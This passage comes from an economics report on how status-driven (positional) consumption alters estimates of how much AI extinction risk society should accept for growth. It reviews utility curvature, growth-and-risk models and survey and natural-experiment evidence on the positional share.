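An economist who uses a curvature of 2 has to specify whether it applies to an individual or to society. An estimate from people's private gambles applies to the individual, because someone deciding how much insurance to buy for her house, or how to split her savings between shares and bonds, takes her neighbours' consumption as given. If she cares about status and the economist doesn't account for that, the economist will overestimate how quickly society's gains from growth diminish.

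Saving is less clear-cut. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that a saver who expects the whole economy to grow takes into account that her neighbours will be richer too. If the positional share doesn't change over time, she discounts her future consumption at the same rate as society. An estimate based on how saving responds to economy-wide growth should therefore recover society's curvature, while one based on how people save when they expect only their own income to rise should recover the individual's.

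The published estimates hint at a gap between individual and social curvature. In Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's summary, a 1975 study of the demand for risky assets found curvature above 1 and probably above 2, while two 1990s studies of how households spread their spending over their lives mostly found about 1 or slightly more. Those results are roughly what we would expect if individual curvature were 2 and social curvature were 1. But the studies were designed to measure something else, and a household's spending varies over its life mainly for reasons particular to that household, such as the arrival of children. Other estimates fit the pattern less well. One study found 2.5 to 3 for people who own shares and 1 to 1.2 for people who own bonds. Another, which estimated curvature person by person, found a mean above 3 and a median of 0.9, so even individual curvature is far from settled.

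Jones prefers a curvature of 2 or 3 for a different kind of reason. He considers a singularity in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. With log utility (a curvature of 1), society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for this. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that macroeconomists usually use higher values. At a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of at most 7.1%.

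This is a judgement about a gamble that everyone takes together, so it bears on society's curvature. Someone who shares it can't also accept the difference form with an individual curvature of 2 and a positional share of 0.5, because that combination gives society log utility and brings back the willingness to risk almost anything for a singularity. At a share of 0.4, the acceptable risk for a singularity would be 28%. With society's curvature held at 2, a share of 0.5 instead lowers Jones's 7.1% to 3.8%. (The last two figures are original calculations.)

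If society's curvature is held at 2, individuals would need a curvature of 4 in the difference form with a share of 0.5, which is more than most of the estimates suggest. In the ratio form they would need 3, which is more plausible.

The argument from singularities seems the best available reason for choosing a curvature, because it concerns the kind of choice Jones models. If it is right, the correction lowers the acceptable risk by slightly less than the positional share, by 37% at a share of 0.4 and 47% at 0.5. But the argument depends on an intuition about infinite consumption, which nobody has experienced. An economist who puts more trust in the evidence from private gambles should expect the correction to be small, or to raise the acceptable risk.

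### Spending now or later

Status effects can also drop out because of timing. According to Johansson-Stenman and Sterner, Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta showed in 2009 that caring about relative consumption doesn't necessarily make people spend too much today, because they will also care about it in the future.

Suppose everyone in a country can either spend $100 now or save it and spend $110 next year, and the positional share is 0.4. If we count only the gains that don't cancel out, the spending is worth $60 per person now or $66 next year, so saving still earns 10%. Each person overestimates the benefit of both options in the same proportion, so caring about status doesn't lead her to choose the wrong one.

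The cancellation requires a constant share. If the share were 0.5 next year, the $110 would be worth only $55, and people would save too much. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner calculate the consumption tax that would correct this. In the example, it is 20% on next year's spending.

Arrow and Dasgupta's argument does not justify ignoring status in the AI debate, even though growth also means having more later and people will presumably still compare themselves with others in a much richer world. Their result depends on having consumption on both sides of the choice, whereas a society that gives up growth for safety trades consumption for survival. If everyone forgoes $100 of consumption to reduce the risk of extinction, the sacrifice costs each of them only $60 in social value, while the reduction in risk keeps its full value, apart from whatever part of safety is itself positional. The factor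 1 − α applies only to the consumption side, so it does not cancel. It also fails to cancel for Layard's overworked employees, who exchange free time for income, because free time carries less status.

The result does apply to some decisions about AI. If a country consumes less this year to build data centres and consume more later, and the data centres don't change the risk of catastrophe, then status is no reason to build fewer of them. Status becomes a reason only when the faster growth they bring also lowers the chance of survival.

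Timing matters in another way if people compare themselves with the past. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's model includes comparisons with what other people used to consume, and they cite a survey study that found people are happier if they have done better in life than their parents. Everyone can do better than their parents at the same time, just as everyone can earn more than they used to, and faster growth makes these improvements larger.

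The length of the delay determines how much this restores. With log utility, a positional share of 0.5 reduced the acceptable risk from 36% to 24%. The acceptable risk stays at about 24% if people compare themselves with what others consumed a year ago, but rises to 31% if the delay is 30 years, about a generation. These are original calculations that assume 2% growth before AI arrives. Comparisons with parents would therefore undo a bit more than half of the correction.

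### When growth also lowers risk

Jones assumes that a world without the new AI is safe. If it isn't, slow growth is also dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that once any risky technology exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for more safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and reduces risk.

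An earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), explains the first part of the argument using state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology. If the world has nuclear weapons and no good defence against them, each year brings some chance of disaster. Moving through that period twice as fast halves the years spent in it and so halves the risk. Staying at that level of technology makes a catastrophe certain eventually. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

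There is also transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies rather than living with old ones. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But doing many at once may be more dangerous than doing them one by one. In that case, the safest growth rate can be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the 2025 paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

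This example uses made-up numbers. State risk is 0.1% a year, and transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate, reaching 1% a year at 10% growth. The table gives the total risk of catastrophe while technology advances by a factor of 2.7.

| Growth per year | Years needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10.4% |
| 2% | 50 | 6.8% |
| 3.2% | 32 | 6.1% |
| 5% | 20 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 10 | 10.4% |

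Risk is lowest when growth is 3.2%. A country growing at 1% should speed up however much its people care about status, because the lower risk would justify it even if the extra consumption were worth nothing. Above 3.2%, faster growth raises risk, and how much faster to grow depends on the social value of consumption. A larger positional share lowers the best growth rate, but never below 3.2%, which is the best rate if all of the benefit of growth is positional. In this kind of model, discounting status gains can therefore justify giving up the fastest growth, but not stagnation.

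The positional share also affects how much safety people should buy. In the 2024 draft, a planner can lower the risk by sacrificing some consumption, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. When society is poor, the sacrifice hurts and the future is worth less, so the planner accepts the risks of new technologies. As society gets richer, the planner spends more on safety, and risk first rises and then falls. Because everyone makes the sacrifice together, the loss is only 1 − α of its private value. A planner who recognises this would buy more safety at every level of income, whether growth is below or above the safest rate.

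Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument from wealth works only if utility is curved enough for people to give up sufficient consumption for safety as they get richer. The planner acts for everyone, so the relevant curvature is society's. If individuals have a curvature of 2 but the difference form and a share of 0.5 leave society with log utility, the value of life rises much more slowly with income, and safety spending may not grow fast enough to bring the risk down. Status would then make growth less protective than the individual's curvature suggests.

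It is also unclear whether AI is on the part of the curve where faster is safer. The basic result in the 2024 draft explicitly assumes that all technologies, protective and dangerous, speed up together. In one of its examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while risky technology accelerates, and the acceleration makes catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. A government can slow the most capable AI models without slowing vaccines or nuclear diplomacy. Gan makes a related distinction between capability and safety research within AI. Slowing capability research spreads the same advances over more months, which adds to the danger from models already in use and leaves the danger from each advance unchanged, so it reduces risk overall only if safety research makes good use of the extra time. Where safety research is productive, a slower pace is safer than full speed,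 so the usual trade-off between growth and safety returns and the correction applies again.

The positional share would enter other models at different points. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's work on regulating transformative technologies, as Jones describes it, society may benefit from delaying adoption if the harm is hard to reverse. Waiting postpones the technology's benefits for everyone, so the positional share reduces the loss from waiting. Its effect on the gain from waiting depends on the harm. If the harm is death, avoiding it is worth as much as before, so the best delay gets longer. If the harm is lower consumption for everyone, the loss and the gain shrink in the same proportion and the share cancels out, as it does in Arrow and Dasgupta's case.

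Jones also summarises a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner in which the risk of extinction rises with total consumption and falls with efforts to reduce it. Because that risk doesn't depend on people's relative position, a general rise in consumption brings its full danger but only 1 − α of its private benefit. For a given curvature of society's utility, a positional share therefore lowers the level of consumption at which growth stops being worth the risk. The same discount would apply to any scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, that sets extra consumption for everyone against a chance of extinction.

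## Survey experiments that measure the positional share

So far this report has assumed a value for the positional share. Economists often measure it by asking people to choose between two imaginary societies. In one, a person has more money but is poorer than the people around her. In the other, she has less money but is richer than they are. The more income she would give up to be richer than the people around her, the higher her positional share.

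Alpizar and colleagues explain the method with a choice between two societies. In society A, you earn $2,500 a month and the average income is $3,000. In society B, you earn $2,040 and the average is $2,000. Prices and everything else are the same. Moving from A to B costs you $460 a month but takes you from well below the average to slightly above it.

Suppose you find the two equally good. In the difference form, that means

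2,500 − α × 3,000 = 2,040 − α × 2,000

α = (2,500 − 2,040) / (3,000 − 2,000) = 0.46

The ratio form, c^(1−α) × (c/R)^α, simplifies to c/R^α, so

2,500 / 3,000^α = 2,040 / 2,000^α

α = ln(2,500/2,040) / ln(3,000/2,000) = 0.203 / 0.405 = 0.50

If you prefer A, your share is lower than this, and if you prefer B, it is higher. Researchers can narrow the range by repeating the question with less and less income in society B until you switch to A.

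### Costa Rican students

Alpizar and colleagues asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica seven such questions, in classrooms and without pay. The students chose the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month, about $1,000 at the time, and the average income was about $1,200. In society B, the average was always $800, while the grandchild's income fell from $1,000 in the first question to $667 in the last. About one student in seven answered inconsistently, choosing A and then going back to B after B had become worse. The table shows the other students' answers, with amounts in dollars.

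| Monthly income the student would give up for a better position | Positional share (ratio form) | Students |
|---|---|---|
| None, and prefers others to be richer | below 0 | 22% |
| Less than $50 | 0 to 0.125 | 22% |
| $50 to $100 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 4% |
| $100 to $183 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 10% |
| $183 to $267 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 8% |
| $267 to $300 | 0.75 to 0.9 | 1% |
| $300 to $333 | 0.9 to 1 | 3% |
| More than $333 | above 1 | 31% |

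The average share is 0.45 in the ratio form and 0.40 in the difference form, but few students were close to either average. About 44% had a share below 0.125, and 31% chose society B every time.

The same students made choices about four kinds of consumption. The survey described each item as a benefit from the grandchild's employer, such as a car worth a given amount, because people normally decide how much to spend on a car themselves. The average shares were 0.55 for cars, 0.56 for housing, and 0.41 for both insurance and vacation (0.50, 0.51, 0.37 and 0.36 in the difference form). Alpizar and colleagues prove that the share for income must be a weighted average of the shares for everything people buy, with weights that depend on how they would spend an extra dollar. An income share of 0.45 is consistent with this because it lies between the shares for vacation and cars.

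The values for insurance and vacation surprised the researchers, because economists usually assume that people hardly compare such things. The researchers suggest that the survey may be partly responsible. In ordinary life a colleague's car is much easier to see than his insurance policy, but the questionnaire showed both equally clearly.

### Estimates from other countries

Earlier surveys used simpler questions. Alpizar and colleagues recount that in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave American students one choice for each item. For income, 48% preferred the society where they had a lower income but a better relative position. Only 20% made the equivalent choice for vacation, preferring one week when others had none to two weeks when others had four. A student indifferent between these vacation options has a positional share of 0.25 in the difference form. In Costa Rica, 49% of students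 had a share above about that level for vacation, so the high Costa Rican value may not hold elsewhere.

*Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing* (Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala, 2002) asked Swedish students to make repeated choices on behalf of a grandchild, a method Alpizar and colleagues later adopted. In one choice, the grandchild would earn either $2,500 where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 where the average was $2,000. This tests whether a student's positional share is above or below about 0.2. Most students cared about both absolute and relative income, and the average concern for relative income was strong.

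The Swedish students' answers also fitted the ratio form better than the difference form in a simple test. In the second of Jones's models, a share of 0.4 and an individual curvature of 2 gave an acceptable risk of 6% in the ratio form and 13% in the difference form, so the test is some evidence for the lower figure. It can't establish which figure is right, because these choices show only which society a person ranks higher. Economists can use them to estimate how much extra income would make up for richer neighbours, but not how fast the benefit of income shrinks, so they still need another source for the curvature.

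A general population can care about relative income as much as students do. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that they treated income as highly positional, while leisure may not have been positional for them at all. An earlier version of the paper reported that car safety might not be positional either, which would support correcting the value of life for status.

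The most recent of these surveys, *Levels and Subjects* (Mageli, 2021), recruited 1,300 people through an online panel designed to represent the US population, and 1,119 gave complete answers. Each person was asked one question on each of five subjects, with the options set so that someone with a share of 0.33 would be indifferent between higher income and higher position. For income, 43% chose the higher position, implying a share above 0.33. Between 42% and 52% of students in Costa Rica had a share above 0.33, so the two groups look similar on this measure.

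A single question can't determine the average share, though. If 43% of people have a share above 0.33 and everyone's share is between 0 and 1, the average could be anything from 0.14 to 0.62 (an original calculation). Narrowing this range requires repeated questions, which the surveys in poor countries used.

Akay, Andersson and colleagues (2014), in *Positional Concerns among the Poor*, interviewed 260 residents of Addis Ababa, whose households lived on an average of $3.79 per person a day after adjusting for local prices. The average positional share was 0.14. It might have been low because the researchers had picked the wrong comparison group, so they repeated the questions for friends, neighbours, relatives, colleagues, people of the same age and everyone else in the city. The average ranged only from 0.13 for relatives to 0.17 for neighbours. Between 69% and 79% of respondents, depending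 on the group, refused even the cheapest improvement in position.

*Positionality in Uganda* (Treuter 2012), a bachelor's thesis, found still lower values among 232 households, about half in a village and half in the capital, Kampala. The average share was about 0.05 for both income and education and about 0.1 for weddings. For income, it was around 0.07 in Kampala and 0.04 in the village.

| Survey | Respondents | Income | Other results |
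|---|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway (1998) | American students | 48% chose position | Vacation: 20% chose position |
| Johansson-Stenman and colleagues | Swedish students | Strong average concern | Respondents also disliked inequality |
| Alpizar and colleagues | Costa Rican students | Share of 0.45 (ratio), 0.40 (difference) | Cars 0.55, housing 0.56, insurance and vacation 0.41 (ratio) |
| *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* | Random sample of Swedes | Highly positional | Cars highly positional, leisure possibly not at all |
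| Treuter | Ugandan households | Share of about 0.05 | Education about 0.05, weddings about 0.1 |
| Akay and colleagues | Residents of Addis Ababa | Share of 0.14 | Relatives 0.13, neighbours 0.17 |
| Mageli | US online panel | 43% chose position | House 25%, apartment 22%, vacation 25%, school test score 55% |

Akay and colleagues also summarise surveys of farmers, which found very little concern with position in rural Ethiopia, little in rural Vietnam and more in rural China. They attribute the low values in Addis Ababa mainly to people there relying on relatives and neighbours in hard times. A neighbour who earns more can lend more, so his raise partly benefits them too.

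If the positional share is 0.14, a general rise in income keeps 86% of its private value. Jones already expected people in poor countries to accept more risk for growth than Americans would. These surveys imply a larger difference, because less of the benefit cancels out for people in poor countries when everyone's income rises.

The evidence is less clear on how concern about relative position changes as a poor country gets rich. Across countries, richer populations seem to be more positional. Within Costa Rica, however, students with richer parents were slightly less positional, as were richer households in Addis Ababa when they compared themselves with neighbours. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that rich people may compare themselves with a richer circle rather than the whole society, in which case a question about the national average would miss some of their concern about relative position.

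Mageli tested the effect of income directly by varying the amounts in the question. When the higher of the two incomes was $2,000 a month, 40% of respondents chose position, compared with 45% when it was $8,000. The difference was 9 percentage points after adjustment for respondents' characteristics. This result agrees with Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's reading that relative consumption matters more at higher incomes. But the amounts made no clear difference for housing, and higher numbers made people less positional about test scores, so the income result could be due to chance. The incomes tested also differed only fourfold, while consumption rises 55-fold in Jones's log-utility example.

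### Problems with the answers

The 31% of Costa Rican students who always chose society B are hard to interpret. In the last question, the grandchild in society B earned $667 where the average was $800. In society A she earned $1,000 where the average was $1,200. Her income is five-sixths of the average in both, so in the ratio form these students gave up a third of her income for no improvement in position. Even someone who cared about nothing except relative income would have had no reason to choose B. (In the difference form there is a reason, because she is $133 behind instead of $200, but it takes a share above 0.83.)

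Some of these students may have found it easier to apply a simple rule than to do seven calculations. Alpizar and colleagues also suggest that people may like to see themselves as caring about status, or as not caring about it, and answer accordingly. When they removed the students who gave the same extreme answer for every item, the average share rose to 0.60 for cars and 0.63 for housing and fell to 0.38 for insurance and vacation.

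They don't report a similar figure for income, but it can be calculated from their published counts. By this report's calculations, students who always chose B contribute 0.32 of the 0.45 average, and excluding both them and the 22% who always chose A lowers the average to 0.30. The lower number isn't necessarily better, because some people really may care only about position and others not at all. But the average depends heavily on answers that may come from a shortcut. Jones's main example has a threshold of 0.4, so a share of 0.45 rules out starting the AI, but a share of 0.30 doesn't.

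The bottom of the scale has a similar problem. Students who always chose A would rather have richer people around them even when their grandchild gains nothing, so their share is negative, but the questions can't measure how negative. Alpizar and colleagues assumed −0.06. If the true figure for this group were −0.3, the overall average would be 0.40 instead of 0.45. The Addis Ababa survey used a share of 0.05 for people who refused every improvement in position, which rules out a negative share for anyone who is pleased by a neighbour's success.

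People can also choose the better position for reasons that have nothing to do with status. Treuter asked respondents to explain their first and last choices. Some said they couldn't handle so much money, or that weddings are a waste, and he excluded their answers. In a classroom questionnaire that doesn't ask for reasons, such people would count as highly positional.

A dislike of inequality is a more common reason. Mageli added a third option in which everyone, including the respondent, had the income the respondent would have in the positional society, and 25% chose it when the question was about income. These people would give up income to avoid being behind but don't want to be ahead. Someone like that welcomes a raise that closes a gap and dislikes one that opens it, so if she already earns the average, she could value a raise for everyone more than a raise for herself alone. A survey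 with only two options would misclassify her as either positional or indifferent to position.

Some researchers ask about a grandchild because people asked about themselves may be thinking of what they earn now, or may not want to seem envious. Self-image does seem to affect answers. In a representative survey by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, most people said that status mattered little to them when they bought a car compared with how much it mattered to others. But asking about a grandchild could bias answers in the opposite direction, because someone who thinks of the grandchild as a typical person may give her the strong concern for status that he believes other people have.

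Mageli randomly assigned people to choose for themselves or for a grandchild. For income, 39% chose position for themselves and 46% chose it for a grandchild. This 7-point difference is too small to explain the gap between Costa Rica and Addis Ababa, where people chose for themselves. Even if the positional share fell from 1 to 0 for everyone whose answer would change, the average would fall by only about 0.07.

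The mix of students matters about as much. Those studying economics, law or social science made up 60% of the Costa Rican sample and were 11 to 19 percentage points more likely than science and technology students to have a positional share above 0.75. If everyone had studied science or technology, about 26% would have had a share above 0.75 instead of 35%, according to this report's calculation from those estimates. Women were also more positional than men in Costa Rica, but Mageli found no such difference in the United States.

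The choices had no real consequences, so respondents had little reason to think hard about them. Alpizar and colleagues wanted their estimates mainly for setting taxes on cars and housing, a use for which some error is acceptable. Their car tax is 31% of the pre-tax price and depends mostly on how much more positional cars are than vacation. If every share were 0.1 too high, the correct tax would be 25%. The AI decision depends on the level of the share. Correcting the same error would lower the positional share for income from 0.45 to 0.35, enough to reverse the decision to start in Jones's example.

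### Averages and votes

A planner who adds up what growth is worth to everyone needs the average share, 0.45, even though few people are close to it. Suppose that five people have a share of 0 and five have a share of 1. A general raise of $100 is worth $100 to each of the first five and nothing to the others, or $500 in total. Ten people with a share of 0.5 would also value it at $500 in total.

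A vote can produce a different result. The median Costa Rican student had a share of about 0.3, assuming that answers are spread evenly within each range. In Jones's main example, starting the AI benefits anyone with a share below 0.4, so just over half of the students would vote for it. But a planner using the average of 0.45 would value the first year of growth at 5.5% of a year's consumption, less than the 6% cost of the risk, and refuse. Students with a share of 0 would gain 4% from starting, while those with a share of 1 would bear the whole 6% cost of the risk and get nothing in return. (These are original calculations that treat Jones's value of life as private.)

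If people with moderate shares gave extreme answers as a shortcut, the average is wrong unless the errors at the two ends cancel out, and in Costa Rica more students were at the top than at the bottom. The median is less sensitive to these errors, since it is the same whether a student above it has a share of 0.5 or 1. A planner who distrusts the extreme answers therefore has a reason to look at the median too, even if she doesn't intend to hold a vote.

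### Choices and later feelings

The surveys are good evidence that many people think relative income matters, but that most don't think it is the only thing that matters. They also separate comparison from habituation more cleanly than a trend in national happiness can, because the researcher changes other people's income while holding everything else fixed.

But holding everything else fixed also excludes the competition for scarce goods that Hirsch described. Alpizar and colleagues told the students that prices were the same in both societies. If the students took that seriously, the share of a private gain that cancels out could be higher than 0.45.

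The answers are also predictions. A student who says that her grandchild would be more content in society B is guessing how it feels to live there while looking at two average incomes side by side. In daily life, few people know exactly what those around them earn, and someone whose neighbours get richer may hardly notice, or may mind more than she expected. Testing these predictions requires data on people whose neighbours did get richer.

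## What happens to people when others around them get richer

Another way to estimate the positional share is to ask people how happy they are and compare their answers with their incomes and the incomes of those around them. Respondents don't have to imagine a hypothetical society or grandchild. But people with rich neighbours differ from people with poor neighbours in many other ways, so several researchers have looked for cases where other people's income, or what people knew about it, changed by chance.

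### Turning happiness ratings into a positional share

In the standard study, thousands of people rate their satisfaction with life, and an economist fits an equation such as

satisfaction = constant + b × ln(own income) − d × ln(others' income)

where b is the gain from one's own income and d is the loss from other people's. (Most of these studies use income because few surveys record spending.) In the ratio form, the positional share is simply

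α = d/b

Suppose b is 0.5 and d is 0.2, with satisfaction measured on a ten-point scale. If a woman's income doubles and nobody else's does, her satisfaction rises by 0.35. If everyone's income doubles, she gains the same 0.35 but loses 0.14 because others are richer too, which leaves 0.21. That is 60% of what she gains when only her income doubles, so her positional share is 0.4.

The units of the scale cancel out, so surveys that ask about happiness in different ways are comparable. But a study has to measure both b and d for the same outcome. Many of the best experiments measure only one, or find an effect on something other than well-being, such as car purchases.

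The method also assumes that a rating of 7 means the same thing in a rich area as in a poor one. Someone whose neighbours get richer may feel no worse but give herself a lower rating because her standard for a satisfying life has risen. The equation would count the lower rating as a loss.

### Neighbours in the United States

The best-known study of this kind is *Neighbors as Negatives* by Erzo Luttmer (2005). He used a survey of about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and matched each person to the average earnings in their area of at least 100,000 residents. He predicted those earnings from the area's mix of industries and occupations and from national pay in each. An area with many car workers therefore counted as richer when car workers' pay rose nationally, regardless of other local changes.

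Luttmer found that people with higher-earning neighbours were less happy than people with the same income and lower-earning neighbours. A rise in neighbours' earnings was about as bad for happiness as an equally large fall in one's own income, which implies a positional share close to 1. The effect was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours, as one would expect if comparison causes it. Because the survey returned to the same people, Luttmer could check whether unhappy people had simply moved to rich areas, and he concluded that they hadn't. Other measures of well-being and behaviour suggested that people weren't just using the happiness scale differently.

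In *Income and Well-Being* (2005), Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell found something similar in Germany. The income of others of similar age and education in the same region mattered about as much for a person's happiness as their own income.

If the share really is 1, growth that raises everyone's income together is worth nothing, and no risk of extinction is worth taking for it. But there are several reasons to be careful about reading the ratio this way.

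Richer neighbours can make a person worse off by raising local prices. When an area gets richer, rents usually go up. Suppose rents rise in proportion to local earnings and a tenant spends 30% of her income on rent. If her neighbours' earnings rise by 10%, her cost of living rises by 3%, which is as bad for her as a 3% pay cut. The equation would then give a positional share of 0.3 even if she never compared herself with anyone. This is the competition for scarce goods that Hirsch described. It may not belong in the correction to Jones's model, because if the model's growth rate is already adjusted for rising rents, subtracting them again would count the same loss twice.

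The gain from one's own income is also hard to estimate. Healthy people tend to earn more and to be happier, so b probably includes some of the benefit of good health. In the example above, if only half of the 0.5 came from income itself, the true positional share would be 0.8 instead of 0.4.

Errors in people's reported incomes make the estimated share too small if the true share is below 1. They lower b, which on its own would make the share look too large. But among people who report the same income, those in richer areas tend to have higher true incomes, so the equation attributes some of the benefit of their own income to their neighbours' income. This lowers d by a larger proportion than b. Suppose the true share is 0.4 and errors account for 30% of the variation in reported income within each area. Then b falls from 0.5 to 0.35, d falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and the estimated share is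 only 0.14. If the true share is 0, richer neighbours seem to make people happier. A true share of 1 still comes out as 1. These are original calculations, which assume that the researcher knows the area's average income exactly. Reporting errors are therefore a poor explanation of Luttmer's high result, but they could explain some of the low ones.

### When salaries become public

In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment that changed what people knew about each other's pay without changing the pay itself. A new website listed the salaries of University of California employees. The researchers told a random group of employees about it, then surveyed all employees about their job satisfaction and plans to look for another job.

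The message doubled the fraction of employees who used the website, and the vast majority of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and jobs and more likely to look for new ones, while those who earned more than the median became no more satisfied.

This is strong evidence that people care how their pay compares with their colleagues', but it can't be used to calculate a positional share, because the experiment measures the effect of learning other people's pay and not the comparable effect of an extra dollar of one's own. Some employees may also have been upset for reasons other than status. Someone who discovers that a colleague earns $10,000 more for the same work has learned that their employer is treating them unfairly, and perhaps that they could earn more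 elsewhere.

The asymmetry affects the average share of the benefit of extra income that comes from comparison. Suppose comparison accounts for 40% of that benefit for people below the median and none of it for people above. If extra income is equally valuable to both groups, the average share is 20%. Ferrer-i-Carbonell found the same asymmetry in West Germany, where poorer people were hurt by being behind and richer people gained little from being ahead.

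Card and colleagues also found that differences in pay rank mattered more than differences in pay levels. This is a problem for using a single positional share. Someone who alone gets a $4,000 raise passes two colleagues in an office where salaries are $1,500 apart, but nobody in an office where they are $10,000 apart. Much of the benefit could be positional in the first office and none in the second. A 10% raise for everyone changes nobody's rank in either office.

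Norway's tax records had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so people could look up the income of almost anyone they knew. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used survey data from 1985 to 2013 and found that after the change, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction grew by 21%.

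These figures can be converted into a positional share with an assumption about how much people compared themselves before the website existed. If they couldn't compare incomes at all before 2001 and could do so fully afterwards, the original gap came entirely from what money buys and the increase came entirely from comparison. Comparison then makes up 0.29/1.29 of the new gap in happiness, which is a share of 0.22. But Norwegians could already see each other's houses and cars. If a fraction s of the comparison was already taking place, the share is

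α = (1 − 1/1.29) / (1 − s)

The table shows original calculations from this formula and the same one for life satisfaction.

| Comparison already taking place before the website | Share from happiness | Share from life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| A quarter | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Three-quarters | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The first row is a lower limit if the whole increase came from comparison. The share would also be higher if the website made comparison easier but still incomplete. But some of the increase may have come from people learning about their own prospects, or from acquaintances treating them differently once they knew their income. Being treated differently is still a status effect, because people can't all become more respected than one another.

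### When the neighbours win the lottery

Lotteries change people's actual incomes. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode, which has about 19 households on average, and gives cash and a new BMW to the people there who bought tickets. About a third of households in a typical winning postcode take part, so winners live next door to people who get nothing. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) studied both groups in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*. The average winner received about eight months' income.

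People who hadn't bought tickets but lived next door to winners ended up with significantly more cars than other people without tickets. But six months after the draw, the researchers found no clear effect on the happiness of either the winners or their neighbours. Calculating a positional share from these results would mean dividing one number near zero by another. Because the winners hadn't become much happier, the lack of an effect on their neighbours isn't good evidence that the share is low.

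*Peers' Income and Financial Distress* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2020) compared very small Canadian neighbourhoods in which someone had won a larger or smaller lottery prize. Prize size is a matter of luck, so the neighbourhoods should otherwise be alike. Larger prizes led to more borrowing and more bankruptcies among the winner's neighbours. In an earlier version of the paper, a 1% larger prize led to 0.04% more bankruptcies, so doubling the prize would raise them by about 3%. The neighbours who went bankrupt after larger wins had more houses, cars and motorcycles, but no more cash or pension savings.

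This is consistent with people borrowing to keep up appearances. But few households go bankrupt, and the study doesn't measure how the rest felt, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the positional share either.

Both lottery studies do provide some evidence about curvature. If people spend more when their neighbours do, Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's general formula implies that society's curvature is lower than the individual's, which can raise the acceptable risk in Jones's second model. The Dutch car purchases and Canadian debts suggest that people do spend more in this way, but they don't show how much this lowers society's curvature. Some of the neighbours may also have bought a car because they saw one they liked, rather than to keep up with the winner.

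### Cash transfers in Kenya

A charity's cash transfers to poor households in Kenya come closer to the ideal experiment, because researchers measured the effects of both a household's own money and its neighbours' money. The transfers went to randomly chosen households, in randomly chosen amounts of about $400 or $1,500, adjusted for local prices, so some villages became richer than others by chance.

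*Your Gain Is My Pain* (Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro, 2015) used this variation and found that a household's life satisfaction fell when its neighbours received more money. The fall more than offset the gain in life satisfaction from receiving a transfer, and it was largest for households that had received nothing.

Taken literally, this means a positional share above 1, so making the whole village richer would make its people less satisfied. That is hard to believe of people this poor, and the share is far above the 0.14 that Akay and colleagues found with survey choices in Addis Ababa. Being left out of an aid programme is also different from having a neighbour who earns more, because a family that sees the house next door get a year's income from a charity for no apparent reason may be angry at the charity.

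A later and much larger experiment in Kenya found, by contrast, that cash transfers raised the living standards of neighbours who received nothing. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 households. Recipients spent much of the money locally, and there was very little inflation. The paper estimated that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. A neighbour's good fortune can therefore improve a family's finances while making it feel poorer by comparison. A study that measures only the combined effect can find a small loss, or even a gain, when comparison matters a lot.

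### Where richer neighbours seem to help

*Economic Satisfaction and Income Rank in Small Neighbourhoods* (Clark, Westergård-Nielsen and Kristensen, 2009) divided Denmark into about 9,000 neighbourhoods and used official records of everyone's income. Danes with the same income were more satisfied with their finances if their neighbours were richer. They were also more satisfied if they ranked higher locally. Among people with the same income in equally rich neighbourhoods, those ranked ten percentage points higher were 0.11 points more satisfied on a six-point scale.

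In the United States, the direction of the effect depends on how large an area researchers choose. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) matched Gallup data on well-being and health to median incomes in people's ZIP codes and metropolitan areas. Well-being tended to be higher where the ZIP code was richer, but lower where the metropolitan area was richer. Errors in reported income might explain some of the difference, because a person's ZIP code is a better clue than their metropolitan area to what they actually earn or own.

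The paper distinguishes four ways in which other people's income can affect a person: public goods, the cost of living, expectations about her own future income, and direct effects, which include both comparison and altruism. They need different treatment in a model of AI growth:

- Richer neighbours pay for better schools and parks. AI growth would bring these too, but they are an extra benefit only if the model's measure of consumption leaves out public services.
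- Higher living costs, as in the rent example, reduce the value of growth only if the growth rate isn't already adjusted for them.
- If a neighbour's raise makes a woman expect one of her own, she is enjoying her future raise in advance. That shouldn't count as an additional benefit of her neighbour's income.
- Comparison is what the positional share is supposed to measure, and altruism lowers it.

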